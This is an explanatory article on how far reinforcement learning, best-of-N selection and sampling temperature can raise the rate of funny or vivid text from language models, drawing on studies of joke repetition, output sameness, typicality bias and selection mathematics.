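# How far can reward optimisation make a language model funnier or more vivid than it already is?

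## What does it mean to steer a language model toward humour or vivid prose?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next piece of text is given the words so far, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. Steering a model toward humour or vivid prose means raising the share of its texts that readers find funny or vivid. The hit rate, $p$, is that share for a given prompt. If 3 captions in 100 get a laugh, $p$ is 0.03.

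Developers can steer a language model toward humour or vivid prose in two broad ways. They can generate many texts and keep the best one, which leaves the model unchanged, or they can change the model, most often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes texts, each text gets a score, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers disagree about how much this can add. Some think it only makes the model produce more often the kind of text it already wrote occasionally. Others think that enough rounds of training can lead to writing the original model would in practice never have produced.

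### How a model writes

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the probabilities when it is low and flattens them when it is high. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

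In an invented example, the text so far is "The old piano sounded like a", and the vocabulary holds only "bell", "storm" and "dentist", with scores of 4, 3 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 72% for "bell", 27% for "storm" and 1.3% for "dentist", the only continuation with a joke in it.

A model that has only learned to predict text is called a pretrained model or base model, and it does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that breaks off just before the name of the US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, John McCain and a string of calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. The first step in turning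 a pretrained model into one that answers questions is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues the next-token training on a smaller set of chosen texts, here questions with good answers. The result is an instruction-tuned model. SFT works just as well on a collection of good jokes, if one is available.

### Judges, selection and training on a score

Every method other than imitation needs a judge to score or rank the samples. The judge may be a person, a language model prompted to rate them, or a reward model. Developers train a reward model on pairs of texts in which people have marked the one they prefer, until it can give any new text a single score.

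The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-N sampling, which draws N samples for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead uses the scores to update the model. PPO, for years the standard algorithm, makes a token more probable when the text around it scored better than a second network had predicted, and clips each update to keep the change in the model small. GRPO drops the second network and compares each sample's score with those of other samples for the same prompt. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, so it needs neither a reward model nor fresh samples. Many training methods add a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their initial values. The starting model is the one from which selection or training begins, whatever training it has already had.

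### Three meanings of "the model cannot do it"

Someone who says that a model cannot write a good joke may mean one of three things. The model may give every good joke a probability of exactly zero. It may give good jokes some probability, but too little for one to appear in any practical number of samples. Or it may produce a good joke that the judge fails to pick. These failures need different remedies, and people arguing about what reward can do often switch from one to another.

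Ordinary sampling hardly ever gives a text zero probability. The exponential in the softmax is positive for any finite score, so every token has some chance at every step. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite text therefore has some chance too, unless the generation rules forbid it. The set of texts with probability above zero is the model's support, and for an ordinary model it contains every joke that anyone could type.

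A nonzero probability of writing a good caption is no reason for optimism, because even a hopeless model gives every caption a nonzero probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even tokens picked uniformly at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of draws. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, producing a particular 15-token caption this way would take around $10^{75}$ draws.

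The exception is that many systems truncate the probabilities before drawing. A common rule, top-p sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to some threshold and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.95, the piano example keeps "bell" and "storm", which together make up almost 99%, and "dentist" now has a probability of exactly zero. The model's own probability for "dentist" is unchanged, so the word can be drawn again once truncation is turned off. But if developers leave truncation on while they collect samples for training, a text that the sampler cannot draw can never receive a reward. Truncation also affects measurement. Yue and colleagues ran their comparisons at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p threshold of 0.95, so their results describe what the models produce under those settings.

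The real argument is over whether good texts are too rare to find. That depends on coverage, the total probability the model gives to good texts, which determines how many samples it takes to find one. The probability of any single text is nearly always tiny. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a good caption has 15 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.2. The whole caption then has a probability of about 1 in 30 billion. But if a million different captions of the same probability would also get a laugh, the chance of sampling one of them is about 1 in 30,000. Finding one would take a lot of computation, but not an unreasonable amount. A model can therefore be passably funny even if it is unlikely to produce any particular joke.

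Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make the idea exact. Let $\pi$ be some better writer, $\hat\pi$ the model, and $y$ a text that the better writer produces for the prompt $x$. Their coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

In words, it is the share of the better writer's output that the model produces at least N times less often than the better writer does. A smaller value is better, despite the name. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N, using on the order of N samples, can come close to the better writer when this share is small but cannot be relied on to do so otherwise. The proof assumes a reward that correctly distinguishes success from failure.

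How many samples are practical depends on the training budget. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained very small models on text puzzles and controlled how often the training games showed the right move. When the move appeared in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 reinforcement-learning runs learned it. With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it.

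For the same reason, observing zero successes does not establish that the probability of success is zero. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, therefore speaks of "effective" support, meaning that successes are common enough to find within a given budget. In one of Qu's experiments, three small models had learned two string operations separately, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two, in 64 attempts per problem. After identical GRPO training, two of the models still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 48% of the problems on an average attempt. The difference was that Gemma already had a very low success rate that the test had missed; the logs show that before training it had found at least one solution on 6 of the 2,000 training prompts.

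Best-of-N returns the judge's favourite sample, which may not be the best one. For this reason, Yue and colleagues measure what a model is capable of with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds, whether or not a judge would have picked it. But a person who wants one good caption still depends on the judge to pick it. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests for language models, reports that GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, chose the funnier of two cartoon captions about 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. A judge with that accuracy will often reject the best caption in a large set of samples.

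### Why humour and vividness are hard cases

A program can check a mathematical answer against the known one or run tests on code, but it cannot verify that a sentence is funny. The practical handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that without a way to check the outcome, reinforcement learning optimises whatever weak proxy it gets, usually with worse results. Even a checkable task gives little protection if the reward is loose. In one run from the handbook, the training score stayed at 0.50 while true accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The engineers caught this because they had a second, exact measure to compare with. Someone who trains a model on a humour score has no exact measure and can only check the score against the judgments of more readers.

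Readers also disagree about what is funny. The best-studied source of data is the *New Yorker* caption contest, in which the magazine prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. Members of the public then rate the entries as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, each caption has between a few dozen and a few thousand ratings, since one reader's verdict wouldn't settle whether it is funny. Some of the disagreement comes from comprehension rather than taste. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) attributes "not getting" a *New Yorker* cartoon largely to failing to see how the caption relates to the picture. So "funny" in this research mostly means "rated highly by a crowd", and a caption that delights a few people and baffles the rest will look mediocre.

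Good examples are also scarce among people who are trying hard. *Humor in Collective Discourse* (Radev, Stent and colleagues, 2015) reports that more than 5,000 readers enter the caption contest each week. The editors pick three captions, and readers vote for the funniest. Three in 5,000 is 0.06%, although this understates the share of decent captions, since the editors would pick three however good the rest were. The contest is in effect best-of-N with people as the writers, an N above 5,000 and professional editors as the judge. It seems unfair to expect a model's first attempt to match the result.

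Vivid prose has the same problems, and the length of the text adds to them. A judge needs much longer to read a page of prose than a caption, and an image that is striking by itself can be wrong for the passage around it.

### The dispute

The main evidence that reward only reweights what the model already samples comes from Yue and colleagues. They compared starting models with their reinforcement-learned versions on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose its most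 probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model solved all 29 within 64 samples, though the problems were not very hard for it, since a single random sample succeeded 23.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues drew far more samples, up to thousands per question, and found that one heavily trained model had gained the ability to solve 48 questions and lost the ability to solve 175.

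The reason is that PPO and GRPO learn from texts the model has just produced. A text that never comes up can't be rewarded, and a group of GRPO samples that all fail doesn't change the model. Applied to humour, the claim is that training might raise a model's share of good captions from one in a hundred to one in three (invented figures), but that these captions would be of a kind the starting model could already produce if sampled enough times.

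Those who hold the opposing view accept this mechanism but point out that it repeats, because each update changes the model that produces the samples. A text that was one in a billion for the starting model may be one in a thousand for a later version, and reward can then act on it directly. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the most striking result of this sort in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Their starting model solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary GRPO with a pass/fail reward did not improve it. They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and switched back to pass/fail once the model had begun to improve. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family.

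Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning can also build new skills out of old ones. A model that could perform two separate string operations learned to combine them, and then handled longer combinations than any in its training. In a blog post on the same work, Yuan and colleagues object that the pass@k evidence for mere reweighting holds only on tasks where the starting model already does well, which leaves little room for new skills to appear. In a similar experiment described in *Select and Improve* (2026), however, reinforcement learning extended the skill of combining operations only if SFT had first supplied some examples of it.

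Lambert has described post-training as drawing out what a pretrained model already contains, but now expects that description to fit light training better than the very large reinforcement-learning runs behind leading models. Qu argues that the question has no answer until we specify the starting model and what it can already do. That seems right, and it resolves some of the apparent contradiction between Yue and colleagues, who mostly studied tasks within the starting model's reach, and Sun and colleagues, who deliberately chose one outside it.

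None of these experiments involved jokes or literary prose, and the difference in rewards matters. A mathematics reward is usually 0 or 1, so on a hard enough problem every sample scores 0 and learning stops. A judge of captions might give one dull caption a 5 and another a 5.5, which lets the algorithm favour the second even though neither is funny. This should support the more optimistic claim, if the grades reflect how funny the captions are. Sun and colleagues could give partial credit because a program that passes more tests is usually closer to working. It is much less clear that a caption scoring 5.5 is closer to making someone laugh than one scoring 5.

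## What do language models already produce when asked to be funny or vivid?

In early 2023, ChatGPT nearly always answered a request for a joke with one of the same 25. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes using ten different wordings of the request, each time in a new conversation. The 25 most frequent jokes accounted for 917 of them (91%), and the top four for about half. The most common, which appeared 140 times, was about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field. All 25 were old jokes that can be found with an ordinary internet search.

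About half of the remaining jokes were variations on the 25 jokes, and some of these no longer worked. In one, a man puts his money in a blender because he wants to make time fly, which mixes up a joke about money in a freezer with one about a watch in a blender. ChatGPT produced fresher jokes when asked for a particular subject. Its joke about physics students had one breaking up with a lab partner because there was no chemistry, although Jentzsch and Kersting suspect that this too came from an existing joke.

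Nearly all the jokes were puns in question-and-answer form. Puns are hard for a language model because they depend on sound, and tokens carry little information about how a word sounds. A model may be most likely to get a pun right when it has memorised it.

Best-of-N selection from all 1,008 samples would have had only 25 different old jokes and fewer than a hundred other texts to choose from.

ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the count with a current model. An informal check suggests that the repetition continued after GPT-3.5. For Axios' *AI asks* (2025), a reporter asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok for the funniest joke they knew, and they repeated each other's jokes.

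### Sameness in other kinds of writing

The best-known study of other creative requests is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as requests for slogans, product descriptions and metaphors, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. To compare the answers, they converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Unrelated answers had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model gave an identical motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

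Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarity scores are hard to interpret, because two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. When they looked only at pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs from the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. But Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to the same requests, so we can't tell how much more varied people's answers would have been.

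The most useful example for vivid prose is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of answers, a larger one that calls time a river and a smaller one that calls it a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues put a nearly identical request to 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The other comparisons included a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, but many of these came from answers that offered several metaphors. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 never appeared as an answer's only metaphor. Among answers with a single metaphor, 85% used a river.

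Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects in the experiment, so these figures probably show less variety than usual. They still show that the models can produce less obvious comparisons but seldom do when given the plain request. If 85% of responses compare time to a river, getting any other comparison takes about seven attempts on average, which requires little compute, but getting the calligrapher may take many more.

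### Pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the same model

These experiments mostly tested chatbots, which are trained on instructions and human preferences. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) examines what that training changes by comparing the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 with four models trained from it in different ways.

The first test asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The pretrained model spread its answers fairly evenly, while the other four strongly favoured 7. Meta's own instruction-tuned version gave 7 most of the time, and the model with only SFT was the least skewed of the four. The models also played rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to the probability of each move. At 70 billion parameters, the larger of the two sizes, the pretrained model lost 49% of rounds, while Meta's instruction-tuned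 version lost 67% because its moves were easier to predict.

West and Potts then had the pretrained model and two instruction-tuned ones write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each subject, people compared five poems from each model, two at a time, with separate comparisons for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The pretrained model wrote the poem ranked most original on all four subjects, but never the one ranked most pleasant. Its poem ranked first for overall preference on one subject, but its median rank for overall preference was 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models.

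The pretrained model's coffee poem ends "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!", while one of the instruction-tuned models begins its poem "Rich aroma fills the air". People might understandably prefer the second and still call the first more original. Across the contests, preference correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). With only 20 poems per model, the exact figures don't deserve much weight, but the split between originality and pleasantness was consistent.

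Other research suggests that preference training causes most of the narrowing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) examines names that recur in machine-written stories, such as Elara in those by Google's Gemma and Elias in those by several other models. It cites Liu's finding that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety while direct preference optimisation reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's frequent use of Elias and lighthouses to 3,053 stories in the data from its later training, so a particular set of training texts can also create such habits.

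### Why preference training might favour the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the people who supply the preferences. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters carry this typicality bias into their judgments, a reward model will learn it from them. Zhang and colleagues write the reward for a text $y$ in answer to a prompt $x$ as

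$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the text, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The pretrained model's probability for the text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stands in for how typical it is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. When $\alpha$ is above zero, the more typical of two equally good texts gets the higher score.

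To test whether $\alpha$ is above zero, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness and checked whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. It did, with $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities. This is decent evidence, but one of two equally correct answers may be clearer, which could make it both more helpful and more probable even if raters have no bias towards probable text. HelpSteer is also not a dataset of jokes, so the result may not carry over to humour.

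The next step is to work out what reinforcement learning does with such a reward. Suppose that training maximises the reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the pretrained model. The best possible solution multiplies each text's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Since the reward contains the logarithm of that same probability, the bias ends up as an exponent:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

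Among equally good texts the second factor is the same, so only the exponent matters. Suppose the pretrained model produces four equally funny jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% (invented numbers). With $\alpha$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.1, $\gamma$ is 7. After training, the probabilities are about 88%, 12%, 0.7% and one in 19,000. The fourth joke would need a true score about 0.97 higher to become as common as the first.

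Real training runs may not reach this theoretical optimum. Also, Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from average probabilities per token, but the formula uses the probability of a whole text, so their value of 0.57 can't be used in it directly. The formula therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

*Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) reports that language models struggled to write humour but outdid crowdworkers at removing it, for instance by turning a satirical headline into a serious one. It attributes the difficulty to next-token training, which it says favours reasonable, probable words over the incongruous twist that a joke needs. If so, the pretrained model has the problem too. The two explanations are compatible, since preference training could exaggerate an existing tendency. In the random-number test, 7 was also the pretrained model's most common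 answer, but by a much smaller margin.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that requires no training. The prompt asks the model to generate five responses with their probabilities. In their example, a chatbot asked five times to "Tell me a joke about coffee" answers each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. With the added instruction, the same request yields five different jokes, including "Cold brew is just coffee that took a gap year to find itself."

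Asking a model for a set of jokes should produce more variety than asking for one, because the most likely response to a request for a single joke is the most typical joke. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests in creative writing (poems, stories and jokes), raised human ratings by 25.7% and recovered 66.8% of the pretrained model's diversity. It also reports that more capable models gained more from the method.

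The model generates the probabilities in the answer as text, so they may not match how often it would tell each joke. In the coffee example, the model assigns 18% to a joke about "latte love", which the direct request never produced. A 2026 paper describes this mismatch in its title, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*.

It's doubtful whether asking for probabilities helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling, which asks for them, with a plain request for many answers, on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93% of the range and verbalized sampling covered 87%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%. The benefit probably comes from asking for several answers at once, which would also explain why so many of the rarer metaphors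 for time appeared only in lists.

### How the jokes compare with human ones

Varied jokes aren't necessarily funny, so variety has to be weighed against how funny the results are. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2026), by Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, offers a good comparison with people using oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny reply to a line of text or a picture. The researchers took 200 topics from two websites where users submit replies and vote on them. For each topic, they picked the human replies with the most votes, the fewest votes and an average number, and generated one reply from each of three models. Four native Japanese speakers rated every reply from 0 to 4.

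| Reply | Mean funniness |
|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 |
| GPT-4.1, asked for a serious reply | 0.98 |
| Top human reply to a different topic | 0.68 |

The models date from spring 2025 and stronger ones have replaced them, yet the best of them came close to an ordinary human player. It seems much further from the top human replies, but that comparison is as uneven as one with the winners of the caption contest. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a top-voted reply had beaten at least nine others, or at least 99 on one of the websites.

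The spread of the scores gives a rough idea of how much more attempts might help. Gemini's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.70. If they followed a bell curve, about 14% of its replies would match or beat the average for top-voted human replies, compared with about 17% of average-voted human replies. Both figures are probably too high, because each reply had only four raters and some of the spread comes from disagreement among them.

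The separate ratings for other qualities suggest that models lack more than variety. Gemini scored 2.28 on novelty, almost the same as the average-voted human replies (2.32). It trailed the top human replies by more on empathy (how relatable a reply is) than on novelty. In one topic, players had to tear up a coupon and say one line. The top human reply was that a funeral director shouldn't say things like "See you next time!" GPT-4.1's reply was a question about whether the coupon now had zero calories. This is unexpected but doesn't connect with anything, and raters gave it 0.75 for funniness, against 2.00 for the funeral director reply. Producing more unusual replies of this sort wouldn't close the gap.

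### Does the pretrained model have a higher ceiling?

If preference training makes good but unusual texts rarer, an experiment that starts from an instruction-tuned model measures a limit that earlier training has already lowered. This would especially affect reinforcement learning. GRPO would learn nothing from eight copies of the joke about the mugged coffee, because they would all get the same score. *PRISM* (2026) argues that in reasoning tasks, improvement stalls and rare but better outputs become harder to find once the samples become variants of one solution.

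Pretrained models may be more varied partly because they write more nonsense. West and Potts kept sampling until they had 20 poems of the right length, so malformed attempts didn't count against any model. Even after that filter, people mostly ranked the pretrained model's poems low. But all the models got a bare instruction, which suits a pretrained model badly, and a better prompt might have produced fewer failures.

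A low average matters less, though, when a judge selects the best of many samples. Suppose that a pretrained model writes an excellent caption once in 200 attempts and gibberish more than half the time, while its instruction-tuned version is nearly always competent but excellent only once in 2,000 attempts (these numbers are also invented). The instruction-tuned model is the better choice for generating a single caption. But in 1,000 samples, the chance of at least one excellent caption is over 99% for the pretrained model and 39% for the instruction-tuned one. Generating the gibberish uses computation, but it doesn't reduce the quality of the best caption selected, provided that the judge can identify that caption.

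That condition is hard to meet. A reward model with a typicality bias would tend to underrate the texts that made the pretrained model worth sampling, and the West and Potts contests suggest that ordinary human preferences might too. Longer pieces are also harder for the pretrained model. A four-line poem can be somewhat strange and still work, but a story has to stay coherent for pages, and each page is another chance to drift off the subject.

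So the case for a higher ceiling is fairly good for short pieces and weak for long ones. For humour it is also indirect, because West and Potts tested poems and Sakabe and colleagues tested no pretrained models. A direct test would draw many jokes from a pretrained model and from its instruction-tuned version, then have people rate the best from each. It should include requests for sets of jokes, because an instruction-tuned model will look more limited than it is if it gets only a plain request for a joke.

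## How far can best-of-N selection raise a rare quality, and what does temperature change?

If a perfect judge always picks the sample that readers would like best, best-of-N can make a rare quality at most N times as common. Real judges make mistakes, so gains calculated by assuming a perfect judge are upper limits.

### The chance of at least one hit

If the hit rate is $p$, a single sample misses with probability $1-p$. Independent samples all miss with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one hit is

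$$1-(1-p)^N$$

| Hit rate | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Samples for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.16% | 1% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

When $Np$ is much smaller than 1, the chance of getting at least one hit in $N$ samples is about $Np$, where $p$ is the hit rate per sample. With a hit rate of 0.01%, 100 samples therefore give about a 1% chance of a hit. With a hit rate of 1%, they give a 63% chance rather than 100%, because some batches contain more than one hit and others contain none.

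The last column is about $3/p$, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit. For small $p$, the chance of no hits in $N$ samples is $(1-p)^N$, which is close to $e^{-pN}$ and falls to 5% when $pN$ is about 3. Someone who keeps drawing until the first hit needs only $1/p$ samples on average, but there is still a 37% chance of finding nothing in that many draws. At a hit rate of 0.01%, a 95% chance of a hit takes about 30,000 captions. At 15 tokens each, that is 450,000 tokens, which takes little compute to generate but is more than most people would care to read.

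An average hit rate over many prompts can mislead because it doesn't show how the rate varies between prompts. Suppose that, on average, 1% of a model's cartoon captions are funny. If the rate is 1% for every cartoon, drawing 100 captions for each will produce at least one funny caption for about 63% of the cartoons. If the rate is 10% for one cartoon in ten and zero for the rest, 100 captions each will produce a funny one for only about 10% of the cartoons, and drawing more won't help.

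### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-N changes the mix of texts that come out, and the KL divergence measures by how much. It takes the texts that selection returns and averages the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made each one. Since best-of-N can't make any text more than N times as probable, the divergence can't exceed $\log N$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove a slightly tighter limit:

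$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This comes to 3.6 nats at N = 100 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in samples adds about 2.3 nats.

Earlier papers treated the formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues show that it is close to exact only when every text is so improbable that a batch is unlikely to contain the same one twice. Captions that each have a probability of 1 in 30 billion easily meet that condition. Their counterexample to the formula being exact is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, selection returns the better one every time, doubling its probability, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large N is.

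ChatGPT's stock of old jokes in early 2023 was closer to the counterexample. The scarecrow joke made up 14% of its answers. If a judge had liked that joke best, the divergence would have levelled off at about 2 nats, and drawing more samples would have kept returning the same joke.

We can use the same units to measure how far a model must move to write nothing but hits. Drawing samples until one is a hit gives a divergence of exactly $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the hit rate. That is 4.6 nats for a hit rate of 1% and 9.2 for 0.01%. Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-N raises the score more for a given divergence, while drawing until a sample passes a threshold raises it more for a given amount of computation.

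### Graded quality and diminishing returns

Funniness comes in degrees, which a count of hits ignores. One alternative is the win rate, the share of contests in which the best of N samples beats a single fresh sample. Beirami and colleagues prove that it can't exceed $N/(N+1)$. If we draw N + 1 samples and set one aside at random as the opponent, then without ties the opponent is the best of them all with probability $1/(N+1)$ and loses otherwise. The limit is about 94% at N = 16, but even a win rate that high doesn't show that the winning captions are funny, because a caption can win by being only slightly less dull than its opponent.

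To estimate the size of the improvement, suppose that the quality of a model's samples follows a bell curve. The average quality of the best of N is then

$$\text{mean} + \text{spread} \times M_N$$

where the spread is the standard deviation and $M_N$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. As *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) sets out, $M_N$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2\log N}$ and gets close to it for very large N. The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly.

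| N | Upper limit on KL (nats) | Upper limit on win rate | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 |

Going from one sample to four adds 1.03 standard deviations, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. Getting twice the gain of 16 samples takes nearly 3,000.

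The number of samples needed to reach a fixed standard rises even more steeply as the standard gets higher. A 95% chance of getting at least one sample two standard deviations or more above the mean takes about 130 samples. Three standard deviations take about 2,200, and four take about 95,000.

The oogiri ratings from Sakabe and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had a mean rating of 1.80 and a standard deviation of 0.70, so the best of four would average 2.52, close to the 2.56 of the top-voted human replies, and the best of 16 would average 3.04. But part of the spread came from disagreement among raters and from some topics being easier than others, and selecting among replies to one topic gains nothing from either. If only half of the variance reflected real differences between replies to the same topic (an invented share), the best of four would average 2.31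 and the best of 16 would average 2.67. So with a perfect judge, between four and 16 attempts might match the top-voted human replies.

The bell curve is also a guess, and its accuracy matters most at the top end, because best-of-N picks from there. If a model occasionally writes something far better than its usual range, large samples help more than the table suggests. If it draws on a fixed stock of jokes, larger samples stop helping once the best joke has appeared.

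### What temperature does to each word

Selection gains more when the samples differ more in quality, and temperature is the simplest way to make them differ. Since the temperature $T$ divides every token's score before the softmax, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$$

In the invented piano example, "bell" is 55 times as probable as "dentist" at a temperature of 1. At 2, the ratio falls to its square root, about 7.4, and the probability of "dentist" rises from 1.3% to 7.8%. At 0.5, the ratio is about 3,000, so the joke almost never appears.

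That example makes a higher temperature look harmless because it has only three words, all of which fit the sentence. A real vocabulary has perhaps 100,000 tokens, most of them wrong at any given point, and a higher temperature raises their probabilities along with those of the interesting words. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives real examples from two prompts. The first is a fantasy scene that breaks off after "The battle that ensued". At a temperature of 1, the model gives "was" a probability of 70.3%, and the six words listed, including "was", "lasted" and "between", total 94%. At a temperature of 3, "was" falls to 11.9% and the six words together to 35%.

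The second prompt is a definition of a rainbow that breaks off after "refraction, reflection and dispersion of". The model continues with "light" 98.3% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 34.4% of the time at 3. Raising the temperature flattens the next-word probabilities for both prompts, even though many words could reasonably continue the fantasy sentence and very few could finish the definition.

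A joke has places of both kinds. The punchline may depend on an improbable word, but the setup needs ordinary grammar and the right facts. Errors also accumulate with length, so a high temperature is riskier for stories than for captions. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that each token has a 0.1% chance of being a serious mistake at a low temperature and a 1% chance at a high one. A 15-token caption would then have no serious mistakes 99% of the time at the low temperature and 86% of the time at the high one. For a 300-token passage, the figures are 74% and 5%.

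### When a higher temperature pays off

A higher temperature may lower the average quality of the samples but still improve the best of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that captions have a mean quality of 5.0 and a spread of 0.5 at a low temperature, and a mean of 4.5 and a spread of 0.9 at a high temperature. The average quality of the best caption is as follows:

| N | Low temperature | High temperature |
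|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 5.51 | 5.43 |
| 6 | 5.63 | 5.64 |
| 16 | 5.88 | 6.09 |
| 100 | 6.25 | 6.76 |
| 1,000 | 6.62 | 7.42 |

The low temperature is better for a single caption, but the high one is better from N = 6 onwards. The two are equal when $5.0 + 0.5M_N = 4.5 + 0.9M_N$, which gives $M_N = 1.25$. $M_N$ passes that value between N = 5 and N = 6.

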